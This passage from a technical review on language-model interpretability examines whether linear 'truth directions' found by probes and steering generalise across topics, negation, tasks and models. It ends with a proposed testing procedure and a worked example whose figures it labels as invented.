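Truth is a hard test for global directions because it applies to factual statements on any topic and in any wording. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found good evidence for a shared direction in the larger LLaMA-2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and recorded the model's activation at the full stop. In these models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95 per cent accurate on translations of Spanish words.

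They then added each direction to the activations of false translations and asked the model whether the statements were true. A score of 0 means no change, and a score of 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. The table gives this score first, then the score for making true statements look false.

| Source of the direction | 13B, difference in means | 13B, logistic regression | 70B, difference in means | 70B, logistic regression |
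|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.89 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| Locations of cities, with negations | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.95 | 0.61 / 1.00 |
| Comparisons of numbers, both kinds | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.66 / 1.03 | 0.54 / 1.02 |
| Likely against unlikely text | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.68 / 0.27 | 0.18 / 0.46 |

A direction found on cities can therefore change a model's judgements about Spanish vocabulary. The last row weakens this evidence. Its direction came from text that is neither true nor false, and separated only probable from improbable endings, yet in the smaller model it was nearly as effective as the city direction at making the model judge false statements true. True translations also tend to be more probable (a correlation of 0.95), so this test can't separate truth from probability. Steering on negated translations,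 where the correlation is −0.89, would have been more informative. The reading test does separate the two, because probes for probability did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements are improbable.

The directions also depended on the model's size and on the layer. In the 13-billion-parameter model, "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" had opposite truth directions, but in the 70-billion-parameter model they shared one. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar change between layers. Probes trained on simple facts classified those facts almost perfectly from layer 4 onward, but in layers 4 to 10 they got almost every negated fact wrong. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both simple and negated facts.

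Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain why negation causes trouble. They model an activation as

a = μ + τt_G + τp t_P.

Here μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G always points from false to true, while the effect of t_P reverses under negation. In the harmfulness example, one part similarly stayed the same in role-play and another reversed. A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds a mixture of the two directions and fails on negated statements.

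The product τp gives the truth of the statement without its "not". For example, "Paris is not in Spain" is true and negated, so τp is −1, which matches the fact that "Paris is in Spain" is false. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found three directions at right angles to each other in Llama-2, for the truth of the whole statement, the truth of the statement without "not", and the presence of "not". An apparent truth direction that changes with context may therefore be a second concept with its own stable direction. Similarly, researchers found stable directions for Othello discs once they described each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, instead of as black or white.

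On topics absent from training, a classifier based on t_G was 94 per cent accurate. On sentences joined by "and" or "or", also absent from training, accuracy fell to 75 per cent. For lies that a model told in role-play, such as when it played an estate agent hiding termites, accuracy was 95 per cent in the first version of the paper and 82 per cent in the conference version. But t_G does not meet the requirement of a single threshold, because the best threshold varied with the statement's length and whether it was negated. The classifier therefore also needed a direction for negation and a correction for length.

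### Evidence that truth directions differ between tasks

Azizian and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were right, one for each of seven tasks ranging from trivia to biology and arithmetic. Most cosines between the probes were below 0.5. Probes transferred well between the trivia tasks but poorly to biology or mathematics. When the probes were forced to use few entries of the activation, most pairs of tasks shared less than 15 per cent of these entries. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports lower cosines for three tasks in five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with none above 0.31 and most below 0.17 in absolute value.

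Cosines of 0.3 or 0.4 show that these directions are far more similar than random directions, which have cosines close to zero in spaces this large, so it is misleading to call them orthogonal. Noise in each probe also lowers the cosine. The correctness of an answer also differs from the truth of a statement. A probe for correctness may pick up how sure the model is, which the model could represent differently in trivia and arithmetic.

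The failures to transfer are stronger evidence. Probes trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on it. No weighted sum of the six directions closed the gap, and neither did a more flexible classifier with 16 small networks. With an ordinary threshold, the probes classified 34 per cent of wrong answers as right on average, and at least 69 per cent in the worst fifth of cases.

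A single probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than the separate probes. A sum of local directions can produce the same result as a global one. Suppose truth shifts activations by (1, 0, 0, 0) in one task, (0, 1, 0, 0) in a second and (0, 0, 1, 0) in a third. The direction (1, 1, 1, 0) separates true from false in all three tasks, even though the three shifts have nothing in common, but it fails in a fourth task where the shift is (0, 0, 0, 1). A direction fitted to several contexts therefore has to be tested in a context left out of the fitting.

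Six tasks may also be too few. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that probes trained on more than 40 varied datasets transferred robustly to other tasks, while probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25 per cent of their accuracy on new data.

### Truth directions of different generality

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models have both general and specific truth directions. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well between five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They failed on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. They also failed when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement counted as the lie. In these two settings, the probes scored an honest statement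 above a lie in only about 55 per cent of pairs, close to chance. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one.

Transfer between the five kinds of statement is good evidence for a shared direction. The evidence is weaker for sycophantic lies, because only the joint probe worked and, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge, it may be a sum of local directions. Chat training seems to widen the gap between sycophantic lies and the other kinds of statement. Probes trained on factual, logical and similar statements ranked honest answers above sycophantic ones in 74 per cent of pairs in the base version of Llama 70B, but in 62 per cent in the chat version.

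They also propose a better way to compare two probes, w_A and w_B, than the ordinary cosine:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B),

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. Differences between the probes count only along directions in which activations vary. If Σ is diag(100, 1), for example, the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.80 but a weighted one of 0.83, and they would give most texts similar scores. The weighted cosine accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in transfer, and the ordinary cosine for 56 per cent.

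The near-perfect fit is less surprising than it seems, because the weighted cosine is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the second probe comes from the test domain and is nearly always right, any probe that correlates strongly with it must also be right most of the time. The formula is still a useful correction, and it is consistent with the earlier finding that the ordinary cosine is a poor guide to steering. The weights should be based on how activations vary when a direction is used for reading, and on how later layers respond when it is used for steering.

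To separate general directions from domain-specific ones, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. They then trained probes for single domains on what was left. These probes were accurate on their own domain and near chance on the others. When the researchers steered Llama 8B on 1,024 factual questions, the domain-specific directions raised the odds of the right answer against a wrong one by about 5 per cent on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7 per cent.

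They conclude that general directions may be enough for monitoring but not for changing behaviour. However, the effects are small and were measured at only one steering strength. The directions also came from a series of trained probes, and the method used to find a direction can matter a lot. In Marks and Tegmark's results for cities in the 13-billion-parameter model, logistic regression scored 0.13 for steering and the difference in means scored 0.77, although both classified the test statements about equally well. A general direction found by difference in means might therefore have steered better.

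In the middle layers of larger models, simple factual statements share a direction that works well for reading whether they are true. There is much weaker evidence for a shared direction that tracks whether a model's own answers are correct across tasks, or whether it is lying to please a user.

### Carrying a vector around a loop

Transfer tests need labelled examples from several contexts. Another approach is to measure how the network's response changes around one activation.

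Suppose someone walks from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around it, and back to the pole, carrying an arrow without turning it relative to the ground. The arrow comes back rotated by 90°. On a flat field, it would come back unchanged. The angle of rotation is called the *holonomy* of the loop, and dividing it by the enclosed area gives a measure of curvature.

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis introduced this measure for image classifiers in *Gauge-Invariant Representation Holonomy* (2026) and proved that it is zero if a layer's activation is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Holonomy above zero therefore shows that the response varies from place to place, but the response can also vary when holonomy is zero. A cylinder's tangent directions turn as one moves around it, for example, yet an arrow carried around a small loop on its side returns unchanged because the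 surface unrolls flat.

Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, applied the idea to the language model Gemma 2 2B. The measurement has four steps:

1. Choose two directions and draw a small circle in the plane they span, centred near a real activation. The radius is 0.6 per cent of the activation's length.
2. At points around the circle, use the Jacobian from layer 12 to layer 13 to find the change that each direction causes in layer 13.
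3. Start with some combination of the two directions. At each new point, replace it with the combination whose effect on layer 13 is closest to the effect at the previous point.
4. After a full circle, divide the angle θ through which the combination has turned by the enclosed area A, giving |θ|/A. The area uses lengths measured in layer 13.

Richards predicted that planes spanned by two active features of a sparse autoencoder would have more holonomy than planes spanned by one active and one inactive feature. Richards fixed the prediction, the analysis and the smallest effect that would count, a 25 per cent difference, before looking at the measurements. Across 390 Wikipedia passages, the planes with two active features had 26 per cent less holonomy (95 per cent interval 14 to 36 per cent).

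Because the analysis was fixed beforehand, the reversal is unlikely to result from choosing a favourable calculation. It could mean that the next layer responds more linearly along directions already in use, which would support the linear view. But the planes with two active features used the strongest suitable pair, so the features' strength may matter more than their meaning. The vectors also stretched and sheared as they were carried around the circles, and differences in this distortion accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in the gap. To compare planes fairly, Richards had to move the circles' centres, typically by 6 to 8 per cent of the activation's length, which may have taken some of them off the manifold.

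The main limit of using holonomy to tell local from global directions is that the circle covers only a tiny neighbourhood of one activation. Even zero holonomy would not show whether a direction works in another context.

### How soon a model reacts to a push

Networks react little to small changes near real activations, as Gupta and colleagues found around the activations for the seven weekdays. In preliminary work from May 2026, researchers tested whether some directions produce a strong reaction after a smaller change than others. They computed the difference in mean activations between English and Mandarin, Python and Haskell, and male and female prompts, with 30 matched prompts on each side. On ten new prompts, they gradually turned the last token's activation towards each direction, keeping its length constant, and measured the change near the end of the network.

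In Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, the differences in means caused a strong reaction at much smaller angles than random directions did. The random directions were differences between activations from unrelated texts, a stricter baseline than arbitrary vectors because activations vary more along them. Directions from sparse autoencoders mostly behaved like the random ones. In Qwen, the reaction curve also peaked at about the angle where steering from English to Mandarin worked best, a turn of about 20° at which about 80 per cent of the tokens were Mandarin.

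The researchers take this as evidence that sparse autoencoders miss the features a model computes with. That seems premature, because they chose dictionary features at random or by how strongly a text activated them, and Arad and colleagues had found that few such features clearly affect the output. The three contrasts are also unusually broad, since a change of language affects every later word.

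A direction that passes this test affects the model on the prompts tested, but it may still be local. Plotting the reaction curve for the same vector on several kinds of prompt would help show whether it is, as long as the researchers also checked that the text changed in the same way each time.

### A procedure for testing a direction

No single test covers the whole range from one prompt to a region, a dataset and all contexts. Together, the following steps can show how far a direction extends:

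1. **Estimate the direction separately in each context.** Vary topic, format and language, and balance anything that might accompany the concept, such as answer labels or sentence length.
2. **Compare the estimates with a noise baseline.** Split each context's examples into halves and compute a direction from each half. Low agreement between contexts means little if the two halves of one context disagree just as much.
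3. **Swap the directions.** Use each context's direction in every other context and compare it with the direction found there. Report every pair, because an average can hide a group of contexts where the direction fails. For a direction fitted to several contexts, leave out the one used for testing.
4. **Test reading and acting separately.** For reading, keep one threshold throughout. For acting, score the text for the concept and for unrelated changes.
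5. **Steer with random directions of equal length.** Include differences between random activations and a direction for a related concept, as Marks and Tegmark did with probable text.
6. **Check that the steps stay near real activations.** Use several strengths, including small ones, and compare each steered activation's distance from its nearest real neighbour with the usual distance between real neighbours.
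7. **Repeat the test on an unrelated dataset.** Fix the direction, threshold and strength beforehand, and use texts that someone else collected for another purpose.

The second step also makes it possible to correct the cosine for noise. If the noise in two estimates is independent, dividing their cosine by √(r₁r₂) estimates what it would be without noise, where r₁ and r₂ are the cosines between repeated estimates within each context. For the assistant axes that Yoo and colleagues computed in English and Swahili, the correction raises the cosine only from 0.378 to 0.41.

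Tests that read a concept from a direction also need a baseline. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, true statements scored higher than false ones in 93.8 per cent of pairs. With shuffled labels, the figure still averaged 58.8 per cent, rather than the 50 per cent expected by chance, because the researchers picked the best layer each time. A score of 60 per cent would therefore not have been evidence of a truth direction.

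### A constructed example

Suppose researchers want a direction for hedging, as in "this may help" instead of "this helps". They compute one from medical advice and test it on legal advice, film reviews and old letters. The numbers in the table are invented. For steering, the table gives the percentage-point rise in hedged sentences, first with the medical direction and then with the direction found in the context being tested.

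| Measurement | Local pattern | Regional pattern | Global pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between two halves of the medical data | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Corrected cosine, medical and legal | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Corrected cosine, medical and reviews | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Reading legal advice, medical threshold | 52% | 91% | 92% |
| Reading reviews, medical threshold | 49% | 54% | 90% |
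| Steering legal advice | 2 / 30 | 27 / 30 | 28 / 30 |
| Steering reviews | 1 / 29 | 3 / 29 | 26 / 29 |
| Steering with a random vector, any context | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reading letters, medical threshold | 50% | 51% | 88% |
| Steering letters | 0 / 27 | 2 / 27 | 24 / 27 |

Suppose also that the steered activations stay about as close to real ones as real ones are to each other. In all three patterns, the medical direction is well estimated and each context has a direction that works. The failures in the first two columns therefore can't come from noise, unrealistic activations or a context in which steering is impossible. In the local pattern, the direction works only in medical advice. In the regional pattern, it also works in legal advice, perhaps because both are cautious professional prose. It would have seemed global if only those two contexts had been tested. The last column supports a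 global reading, but it covers only four kinds of text.

Real results will often be less clear. If the corrected cosines are low but every swap works, the model responds in the same way to several vectors, and the medical direction can still be global. If reading works in each context only after a new threshold is chosen, the direction carries information about hedging everywhere but doesn't meet the requirement of a single threshold, like t_G for truth. If reading works in every context but steering works in none, the next thing to try is steering with a difference in means at several strengths. If a random vector raises hedging as much as the medical one, the steering is probably strong enough to disrupt the text in general, and the results are not evidence about hedging.
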